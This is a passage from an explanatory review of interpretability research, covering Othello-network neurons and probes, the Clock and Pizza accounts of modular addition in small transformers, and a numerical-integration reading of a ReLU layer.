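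In layer 5, which has 2,048 neurons, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 neurons. The other 1,135, or 55 per cent, fell short. Some of them may still follow rules that are too long for the trees. A tree can check at most four squares, but it would need to check five to recognise an empty square followed by three opposing discs and one of the player's own. Other neurons may work only as part of a group, which a method that studies one neuron at a time would miss. The 55 per cent therefore reflects both the limits of the method and the untidiness of the network.

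The researchers then replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of the trees that described them, across several layers at once. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance dropped sharply. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the output.

Singh and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether a neuron's rule identifies its specific function. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other one did. The results were weaker for the central sixteen squares. On the remaining squares, the move lost more than 99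 per cent of its original probability in 7.7 per cent of the first group of positions and 0.76 per cent of the second.

The tenfold difference shows that the rules pick out neurons with the right function. But in over 92 per cent of the cases where the chosen pattern was the one that mattered, the move kept at least a hundredth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also predicts these moves in ways they have not found.

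### Shared parts behind the 192 directions

The description of the stored board has become tidier since 2023. A separate linear probe for each of the 64 squares, with three directions per probe, gives 192 directions and 98,304 weights. This list treats every direction as unrelated, so it doesn't reflect that "mine on D3" and "mine on D4" involve the same colour, or that the two squares are neighbours.

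Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built the directions from shared parts. Their probe has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each colour (counting "empty" as a colour). A linear map M turns the activation h into a table of numbers, B = M(h). The score for colour c on square s is then

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c.

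In a toy version, suppose the vector for D3 is (1, 2) and the table has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, 2). We multiply the first row by 1 and the second by 2 and add the results, which gives (−3, 5). If the colour vectors are (1, 0) for empty, (−1, 1) for mine and (−1, −1) for theirs, the scores are −3, 8 and −2, so the probe reads D3 as "mine". To read another square, we change only the square's vector.

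The square and colour vectors are fixed after training, so each score is still a weighted sum of the activation. The new probe is a shorter way to write linear probes, and one can calculate the 192 directions from its parts. With 52 numbers per square and two per colour, it needs 56,582 weights. With 64 numbers per square, it has enough room to store every direction separately and only rewrites the original probes, so only the smaller version is informative.

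Any table of directions with some redundancy can be compressed, so Lee and colleagues compared their probe with a standard method that compresses the linear probes without separating squares from colours.

| Reading of the board | Number of weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate linear probes | 98,304 | 99% |
| Shared square and colour vectors | 56,582 | 99% |
| Standard compression, about the same size | about 56,000 | 85% |
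| Standard compression, larger | about 84,000 | 99% |

They also used the new probe to edit the board, replacing one colour vector with another for a chosen square. The edits brought the errors in the network's predictions close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear probes did about as well. Both results somewhat overstate how well the edits work, because the researchers searched for the best edit strength separately for each test position.

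The square vectors reflect the layout of the board, although nobody gave the probe that layout. For a typical square, about 60 per cent of the nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it. The row and column distances between squares explain 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, that figure fell to 24 per cent. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the statistics of Othello positions, but much of it from the network.

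Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself combines square and colour vectors, and they did not study how the parts of their probe relate to the network's circuits. Their result gives a shorter description of how the network stores the board, but it doesn't change the description of the local rules.

### Storage and computation

We can learn little from a clean stored variable about the process that produced it. A probe reads only the total of what the components have added to the residual stream. If the A4 rule wrongly pushes C4 towards "theirs" and three later neurons push it back, a probe after the last correction gives the same result as if one exact calculation had produced the value.

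Accurate probes and successful edits can establish how a network stores a variable, but claims about how it computes the variable therefore need their own tests. A researcher has to describe the steps and show that the network still works when those steps replace its own components. Singh and colleagues did this for the neurons that their trees describe well, but they used a separate tree for each neuron, so even the successful part of their explanation is a long list of trees.

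The relative labels shortened that list, since a neuron like the one Nanda studied for C0 needs one rule instead of two. The same reduction applies to all 1,036 patterns, but it only halves the list. The cleaner reading explains how the network stores the board, but the best available account of how it computes the board is still messy.

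## Modular addition: two algorithms read as one

Tracking an Othello board is complicated, so it isn't surprising that the network's method looks untidy. Addition modulo n is much simpler, yet in 2023 researchers concluded that nearly identical networks learn different algorithms for it. Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks share one algorithm, though in different senses.

### Numbers on circles

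Addition modulo n keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by n. A clock face does this with n = 12, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Most of the experiments use n = 59, so 40 + 30 = 70 becomes 11. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 59 possible answers. Its prediction is the answer with the highest score.

The network starts by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each input. Nobody tells it that 12 comes after 11, but training usually arranges the embeddings in circles, a pattern for which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies. On one circle, the number a sits at the point

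E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πf/n.

The whole number f is the circle's frequency. With f = 1 and n = 59, each number is 6.1 degrees further round than the one before. With f = 17, the step is 103.7 degrees, so neighbouring numbers end up far apart. One embedding can contain several circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one of their networks.

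One circle is enough in principle, but the right answer barely beats its neighbours. Suppose the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the true sum. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994. If we add up the scores at frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer gets 3 and the best wrong answer gets 1.94, so a little noise no longer changes which answer wins.

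### Adding angles or averaging points

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues had examined a transformer trained on this task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They concluded that it adds the two angles, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

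The results are the coordinates of the sum on the circle. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct remainder. The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. A weighted sum can't do this, but attention can, because a head works out from the tokens how much weight to give the information it moves.

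The alternative that Zhong and colleagues proposed, the Pizza, averages the two points:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum modulo n have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices, which explains the name. The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, and the network's hidden layer doubles it. The final score is

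Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This needs weighted sums and absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The price is the extra factor at the front, which shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Here are two sums modulo 59 at frequency 1, both with the answer 11:

| | 40 + 30 | 20 + 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the inputs | 244.1° and 183.1° | 122.0° and 305.1° |
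| Clock: total angle, less 360° | 67.1° | 67.1° |
| Pizza: angle of the midpoint | 213.6° | 33.6° |
| Pizza: twice that angle, less any full turn | 67.1° | 67.1° |
| Answer (67.1° divided by 6.1°) | 11 | 11 |
| Clock score for 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza score for 11 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

The Pizza's midpoint for 20 and 50 is so close to the centre that slight noise could change its angle completely. Other circles make up for this. At frequency 17 the two numbers are not nearly opposite, and the Pizza score for 11 is 0.44.

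### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer transformer. One had ordinary attention, which can vary with the input. In the other, they fixed all the attention weights at the same constant, so attention could only add the two embeddings. They then looked for differences the two formulas predict.

Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, tests whether the network treats the two embeddings interchangeably. They calculated how a small change in each entry of E_a would change a given score, did the same for E_b, and took the cosine similarity of the two lists. They averaged this over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. A network that uses only the total E_a + E_b must get 100 per cent. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the two lists generally differ. The constant-attention network averaged 99.37 per cent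 and the ordinary one 33.36 per cent.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b:

q = (average spread of the scores among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs),

where "spread" means standard deviation. The Pizza's extra factor depends only on the difference, so pairs with the same difference should get the same score and q should be near 0. In the Clock the difference should not matter, so q should be near 1. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

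Zhong and colleagues also replaced the constant-attention network's embeddings with just one of its circles. The Pizza formula then explained about 99.2 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With one circle the network was right 32.8 per cent of the time, and it failed on pairs of numbers with particular differences, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles it was right 91.4 per cent of the time, while the ordinary network was always right.

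This is strong evidence that the constant-attention network uses the Pizza algorithm. The evidence that the other network uses the Clock is less direct. Its gradients are asymmetric and it is insensitive to a − b, as expected if it used the Clock, but another method could have both properties.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, they trained many networks with different mixes of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention had the Pizza's signature and those with mostly ordinary attention had the Clock's, with a sharp transition in between. In wider networks, the transition came at a larger share of ordinary attention. Some networks near the transition may have used the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others. All the networks they compared got every validation example right, so they differed only in how they computed the answers.

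The comparison covered only networks whose embeddings passed the test for circles, which were 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

Their result mattered because it seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If small changes in design produce different algorithms for adding two numbers, then understanding one large network might not help us much in understanding another.

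### Approximate cosets

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow a pattern similar to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem states that if n is a product of whole numbers that share no factors, a number's remainders after division by each of them determine that number modulo n.

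Suppose we add 50 and 51 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. The numbers are 1 and 2 modulo 7, so their sum is 3. They are 11 and 12 modulo 13, so their sum is 23, which reduces to 10. The answer must therefore be in both {3, 10, 17, 24, …} and {10, 23, 36, 49, …}. The only number below 91 in both sets is 10, which matches the remainder when 50 + 51 = 101 is divided by 91. Sets like these, whose members all leave the same remainder, are called cosets.

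A neuron can detect a coset if it responds to a wave of the right frequency. With modulus n = 91 and frequency f = 13, the wave cos(2π · 13a/91) equals cos(2πa/7), so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 7, which form a coset. But with a prime modulus such as 59, no nonzero frequency gives a wave that depends only on the remainder modulo a smaller number. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle.

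At frequency 17, for example, adding 7 to a number turns it by 17 × 7 = 119 steps of 6.1 degrees. That is two full turns and one step, so 4, 11 and 18 are neighbours on this circle. The numbers within two steps of 11 on each of the three circles mentioned earlier are:

| Frequency | Numbers within two steps of 11 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30, 50, 11, 31, 51 |
| 17 | 56, 4, 11, 18, 25 |
| 44 | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 |

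Only 11 is in all three sets. Real neurons are less selective, because a wave is positive over half its circle. The network also adds up graded scores instead of intersecting sets as in the theorem. But the principle is similar. Each frequency favours many answers, and only the correct one scores well at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues model each neuron in the first hidden layer as a "simple neuron", the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. If the waves peak at a = s and b = t, the neuron raises the score of s + t the most, followed by the neighbours of s + t on its circle. For example, a neuron with frequency 17 that peaks at a = 5 and b = 6 raises the score of 11 the most. Because 12 is one step forward from 5 on this circle and 58 is one step back from 6, the neuron also responds strongly to 12 + 58, which has the same answer.

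### How many frequencies a network needs

The paper also gives a bound on how many frequencies are enough. It assumes that the network picks m frequencies at random and scores each candidate c by

h(c) = the sum over the m frequencies of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n).

The correct answer scores m. Let δ be the margin parameter, so that the correct answer should beat every other by more than δm, and let ρ be the required probability that it does. The theorem states that this many frequencies are enough:

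m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the term ln(2 − 2ρ) is zero, so the numerator is 2 × 4.078 = 8.155. The denominator is ln(31.42) − 1 = 2.447. Their ratio is about 3.33, so four frequencies are enough. With probability at least 1/2, the correct answer then scores 4 and every other answer scores less than 3.6. Raising that probability to 0.9 brings the number of frequencies to five. Multiplying n by ten adds only about two frequencies, because the bound grows with the logarithm of n.

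This guarantee is for randomly chosen frequencies, so a network with well-chosen ones can work with fewer. The three frequencies in the earlier example already give a margin of 1.06.

McCracken and colleagues tested the predicted growth by training networks on a wide range of prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve in networks with constant attention, ordinary attention, or no attention. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn about n/2 frequencies. The researchers don't know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful.

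They also replaced the neurons in their networks with fitted waves. In most training settings, the networks stayed as accurate as before, whether or not attention could vary. In the first layer of the transformers, the replacements were simple neurons. Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of replacement test on the Othello network.

The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to learn the exact theorem when n is composite, but they often found that only one of a network's frequencies divided n. With n = 66, networks did prefer frequencies that produce exact cosets, which supports the analogy. A prime n has no smaller remainders to combine, so "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" mostly means that several frequencies together identify the answer. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that several circles correct each other's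 errors. The newer paper adds a bound on the number of circles and a single formula for the first layer's neurons.

A similar dispute concerns networks trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, with the addition of angles as a special case. Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits built on cosets. McCracken and colleagues see this as a link between the two tasks, and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for all group operations, the class that includes both. They had not tested the many cases between addition and permutations. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken,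 Hilgert and colleagues (2026) have since covered one of these cases, the addition of lists of numbers modulo a prime, and report a multidimensional version of the theorem.

### Discs and tori

In December 2025, much the same team made the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks have the same internal geometry, and that the Clock does not occur in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*).

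Their argument starts from the simple neuron. Write θ_a for 2πfa/n and θ_b for 2πfb/n. Before the ReLU, the neuron computes

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where φ and ψ, its phases, determine where the two waves peak. If the phases are equal, we can expand both cosines and collect the terms:

cos φ · (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θ_a + sin θ_b).

The neuron depends on only two numbers, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b, whatever its phase. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm, so any number of such neurons at one frequency still describe points on a flat disc.

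If each neuron's two phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These give one point on each of two circles, and all the possible pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two points in each pair flattens the torus into the disc.

The Clock would produce neither shape, because it requires cos(θ_a + θ_b), and no weighted sum of the four numbers equals that. The theorem excludes the Clock only by assuming simple neurons, which have no term that multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks satisfy this assumption.

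Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, labelled Pizza and Clock. They grouped the hidden neurons by frequency and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group.

That number alone doesn't rule out the Clock, because a circle also needs only two directions. The shape distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. In an ideal Clock, all 3,481 input pairs would fall on 59 points around a circle, one for each answer. In both networks, the points filled a disc instead. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

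For comparison, the team trained two kinds of network without attention. The kind that adds the embeddings before the hidden layer produced a disc, while the kind that places them side by side produced a torus. In the torus, four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

They then trained many more networks and recorded, for each neuron, the pair (a, b) that activated it most. (The main text reports 703 networks in total, while the appendix reports 703 of each of the four designs.) A simple neuron with equal phases peaks on the line a = b. Neurons in both kinds of transformer mostly peaked on or near this line, while the peaks of neurons in the side-by-side networks were widely spread.

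A separate test counted the holes in the shapes formed by groups of neurons, using 100 networks for each design and depth. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed space. In the first layer, the groups mostly formed discs in both kinds of transformer. In later layers they formed discs or circles, and a circle is the expected shape once a network has worked out the answer.

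### Whether the two unifications hold

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem unifies the networks by describing them more abstractly. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that can use different data structures, and acknowledge that "very different" Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the same features. This is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues reported. The bound on frequencies leaves out the Pizza's extra factor, which was the main difference between the two methods. It shows that the networks solve the task by combining a few frequencies, but not whether they combine a and b in the same way.

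The claim about geometry does contradict the earlier paper, because it concerns the step where the Clock and Pizza are supposed to differ. The best evidence for it is that the released Clock network had a disc where the Clock algorithm would produce a circle. The claim may also explain why the original measures separated the two kinds of network. The side-by-side networks have no attention and therefore no obvious way to multiply, yet they scored low on gradient symmetricity and high on distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues treated as signs of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures detect neurons with unequal phases. Networks with ordinary attention can learn unequal phases more easily than networks with constant attention.

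The statistics are less tidy than the paper's summary of them. The team compared designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. The comparisons in the appendix include these:

| Designs compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
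| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The appendix concludes that the two kinds of transformer are very close "under all metrics", but its own table describes the value of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity as a very strong difference. Zhong and colleagues had therefore found a real difference on at least that measure. This alone doesn't show that the transformers use two algorithms. Networks with constant attention and networks with added embeddings differ even more on the same measure (1.273), yet both produce the Pizza's disc. A large discrepancy can therefore reflect a small but consistent difference between networks that work in much the same way.

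The claim that the Clock never arises is also too strong. The appendix reports that in networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons combine a simple wave with a second term that depends on a + b, as the Clock requires. It describes attention as a non-linearity too weak to make all the neurons work this way. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract by the same group, reports that both kinds of transformer contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and in the final scores.

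Clock-like terms in the final scores are not evidence of a separate algorithm. Any network that adds correctly must produce scores that depend on a + b, and the Pizza formula contains the same cosine as the Clock formula. The two methods should differ in the first layer, where simple neurons seem to be enough. McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with simple ones, which also removed any Clock-like terms, and most networks with ordinary attention remained accurate.

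For the first layer of networks with circular embeddings, this meets the conditions for a reversal set out at the start. One formula with adjustable phases replaces two algorithms, and it describes the released Clock network better than the Clock algorithm does. The reversal is less complete than in Othello because ordinary attention still makes a measurable difference. The case is also weaker for networks between the two extremes of attention, where Zhong and colleagues suspected hybrids, because the later statistics compare only the extremes.

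### Follow-up work in 2026

Later papers support parts of the new account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports neurons with a single frequency and aligned phases in networks without attention. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that each neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases in a 1,024-neuron network trained on addition modulo 15. Its theory treats the input phases as independent and evenly spread, the condition for a torus.

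However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training a network with only one neuron does not always produce a single frequency. This doesn't contradict measurements on networks with hundreds of neurons, but it means the task alone doesn't guarantee single-frequency neurons.

Researchers still use the name "Clock" after the dispute. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication modulo 113, which becomes addition modulo 112 when each non-zero number is written as a power of 3. The paper calls the network's algorithm a clock, but reports that after attention the residual stream approximately holds the waves for both inputs. Together these waves can form a torus or a disc, whereas the original Clock would already have combined them into the angle of the sum. Researchers studying arithmetic in language models also describe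 Clock-like addition.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, presented at a 2026 conference, treats the step from torus to circle as established and uses it to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network fail. The most effective changes were concentrated at the frequencies the network uses, and an attack designed for one network worked on another to the extent that the two shared frequencies. These results support the account of how networks use several frequencies, but they would be expected from either the Clock or the Pizza.

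*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses more directly whether a network needs to multiply. It considers a layer of ReLU neurons that each add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. The two waves have independent random phases, and the neuron's output phase is their sum. The paper proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, so a wide enough network can add modulo a prime without attention or the Clock's multiplication step.

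## Modular addition: an unexplained hidden layer read as numerical integration

In the Pizza algorithm, the network's hidden layer doubles the angle of the midpoint between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues showed that the layer does this, but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) that the evidence for this step came from running the layer on every possible input. With a modulus of 59, there are 3,481 pairs of inputs, so the explanation was in effect a table with 3,481 rows.

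Reading the weights directly doesn't help much. Each of the layer's 512 neurons applies a ReLU to a weighted sum. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross on the same work, shows part of the list for one network. It begins with ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253) and ReLU(−0.164x − 1.100y + 0.205), and nothing in it suggests doubling an angle.

Yip and colleagues propose a much shorter account. Each neuron supplies one sample of a curve, and the output weights add up the samples to estimate the area under it. This is numerical integration, which estimates an area by cutting it into thin rectangles. Here the area equals the output of the Pizza algorithm.

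### What the neurons have in common

Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers with constant attention, each from different random starting weights, and studied one in detail. That model uses four circles, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a wave of one frequency explains more than 96 per cent of the variation in the ReLU's input and more than 98 per cent of the variation in the output weights. The neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each circle.

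Within a group, neurons differ mainly in their phase φ. Leaving aside its overall strength, a neuron computes

ReLU(½cos(wa − φ) + ½cos(wb − φ)), where w = 2πf/n as before.

For each candidate answer c, the neuron then multiplies this number by a weight of cos(wc − ψ) and adds the result to c's score. The output phase ψ was almost exactly 2φ. This makes sense because, if we write φ as ws, the neuron responds most strongly when a and b both equal s, and the doubled phase gives the largest weight to their sum, 2s. The LessWrong post *interpreting modular addition in mlps* had proposed the more general rule that the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

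The phases in each group are spread around the whole circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore similar to integrating over φ.

### The integral

The identity that gave the midpoint also simplifies the neuron. Its output is ReLU(A cos(φ − θ)), with

A = cos(w(a − b)/2) and θ = w(a + b)/2.

The size of A is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle, and θ is half the angle of the sum. The layer has to turn θ into 2θ, and the following integral over a full turn does this:

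∫ ReLU(A cos(φ − θ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3)|A| cos 2θ.

To derive it, suppose first that A is positive, and let u = φ − θ. The ReLU is zero unless u lies between −π/2 and π/2. In that range we can expand the other factor:

cos 2φ = cos(2u + 2θ) = cos 2u cos 2θ − sin 2u sin 2θ.

The sine term contributes nothing, because its values at u and −u cancel. This leaves A cos 2θ times the integral of cos u cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2. The integrand equals ½(cos u + cos 3u). Over this range, cos u integrates to 2 and cos 3u to −2/3, so the integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3. If A is negative, adding half a turn to θ makes it positive and leaves cos 2θ unchanged, which is why the formula contains |A|.

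The same steps with sin 2φ give (2/3)|A| sin 2θ. Since the neuron's weight for answer c is cos(wc − 2φ) = cos wc cos 2φ + sin wc sin 2φ, the total score is

(2/3)|A|(cos wc cos 2θ + sin wc sin 2θ) = (2/3)|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Apart from the constant 2/3, this is the Pizza formula.

The derivation also shows that only the absolute-value part of the ReLU contributes to the doubled angle. We can write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 part gives a wave in φ, which integrates to zero when multiplied by a wave of twice the frequency.

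### A version with eight neurons

A real layer has a finite number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Suppose a network has eight neurons at frequency 1, with phases 45 degrees apart, and receives 40 + 30 modulo 59. The midpoint is at θ = 213.6° and A is 0.862. Four of the neurons output zero, and the others contribute to the score of the correct answer, 11, as follows:

| Phase | Neuron's output | Weight for answer 11 | Product |
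|---|---|---|---|
| 135° | 0.171 | −0.921 | −0.157 |
| 180° | 0.718 | 0.389 | 0.279 |
| 225° | 0.844 | 0.921 | 0.778 |
| 270° | 0.476 | −0.389 | −0.185 |

The products add up to 0.715. Each neuron stands for an eighth of a turn, so we multiply by 2π/8 and get 0.561. The exact integral is 2/3 × 0.862 = 0.574, so the estimate is about 2 per cent too low.

Other inputs are less lucky. The error depends on where θ falls between the phases. For a midpoint on the edge of the circle (A = 1), the correct answer's exact score is 0.667, and the estimates range as follows:

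| Evenly spaced phases | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.571 |
| 8 | 0.601 | 0.785 |
| 16 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.673 |

Four neurons are useless, but from eight onwards each doubling cuts the largest error to about a quarter. A single neuron therefore means little, unlike the neurons in the Othello network that detect particular patterns of discs. The abstract of *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* presents this as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches. That conclusion fits this layer but is too general, since the Othello neurons behave much like switches.

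### Tests on trained networks

To test the account, Yip and colleagues treated each neuron of a trained network as a rectangle, with its width given by the weights and its height by the curve's value at the neuron's phase. They compared the total area with the exact integral for all inputs. They also used the weights alone to calculate a bound on the error that holds for every a, b and c. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the sampled height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. The bound is the sum of these worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the neuron's phase.

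| Frequency | Error measured on all inputs | Bound from the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The errors are fractions of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 would be no better than predicting zero everywhere. The measured errors are good evidence that the layer approximates this integral. The bounds are informative but loose, roughly 11 to 16 times the measured error, and they cover only the absolute-value part of the ReLU. For the whole ReLU, the best bound at frequency 12 is 0.55, which is larger than the integral's average size of 0.42 and so doesn't guarantee that the approximation is better than predicting zero.

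The account fits most of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. Yip and colleagues measured errors only for the first 100, which gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. The errors were below 0.1 in 82 per cent of these combinations.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports an experiment that separately tests the integral, although it wasn't designed to. The experiment trained a network without attention on addition modulo 23, then replaced its ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value or the square, but with z itself or z³ its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing.

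The integral explains this pattern. A replacement for ReLU works if applying it to cos u produces a wave at twice the angle. The square works because cos²u = ½ + ½cos 2u. The cube fails because it produces only cos u and cos 3u, which both cancel in the integral. A table of the ReLU layer's outputs would have given no reason to expect either result.

The same paper used hand-built networks of 128 neurons to test whether the phases must cover the whole circle. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the average loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability. When they covered the full circle, the loss was practically zero.

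### The cost of checking

Yip and colleagues measure how well they understand the layer by how much computation it takes to verify their account. The layer connects 128 input numbers to 512 neurons through 65,536 weights, so running this step on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications. They aim to verify their account in a number of steps that grows only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, here about 69,000 if we ignore constant factors. Bounding the integral takes even less computation, since it uses only each neuron's phases and width. The advantage grows with the modulus, because doubling the modulus quadruples the number of pairs.

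The measure comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have no hidden layer. They attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it. Checking every input took about 140 trillion operations and established an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that used the network's division into separate paths took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2 million and guaranteed at least 70.2 per cent.

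One has to consider a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee together, because a trivial proof can always guarantee an accuracy of at least zero. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

But a weak guarantee doesn't mean that the explanation is wrong. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors are a major obstacle to strong guarantees, because a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. The guarantee also depends on the proof technique, and without one refinement it fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent for about the same number of operations.

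The short check is also incomplete for the hidden layer, because it leaves out the neurons' constant terms and the information that bypasses the layer. Yip and colleagues list a bound on the network's full scores as future work. The integral doesn't fully replace the table of results under the conditions set out at the start, because the table is exact and the integral is off by a few per cent. But it gives the same output as the Pizza formula and explains why the formula holds.

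### Uneven phases

In the network studied in detail, the gaps between neighbouring phases at frequency 12 average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The standard deviation would be zero if the phases were evenly spaced and about equal to the average gap if they were placed independently at random, so the real phases are much closer to random. Yip and colleagues call phases roughly uniform if the standard deviation is smaller than the average gap, and only 54 of their 100 networks met this loose criterion.

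By a rough calculation, a gap of 0.054 implies about 116 neurons. If they had equal weights, their error would be below 0.1 per cent with evenly spaced phases and typically 20 per cent or more with independent random phases. The measured error is 5 per cent, so training must compensate for some of the unevenness, either by adjusting the weights or by balancing the phases around the circle.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how unevenly spaced phases can be good enough. If we replace the ReLU with a square, the unwanted terms contain only 2φ and 4φ. They cancel whenever the points at these angles on a circle average to the centre, which doesn't require equal gaps. The paper's theory of training suggests where the phases come from. In very wide networks with small random starting weights, the input phases start uniformly spread and stay that way while the output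 phases move to twice their values.

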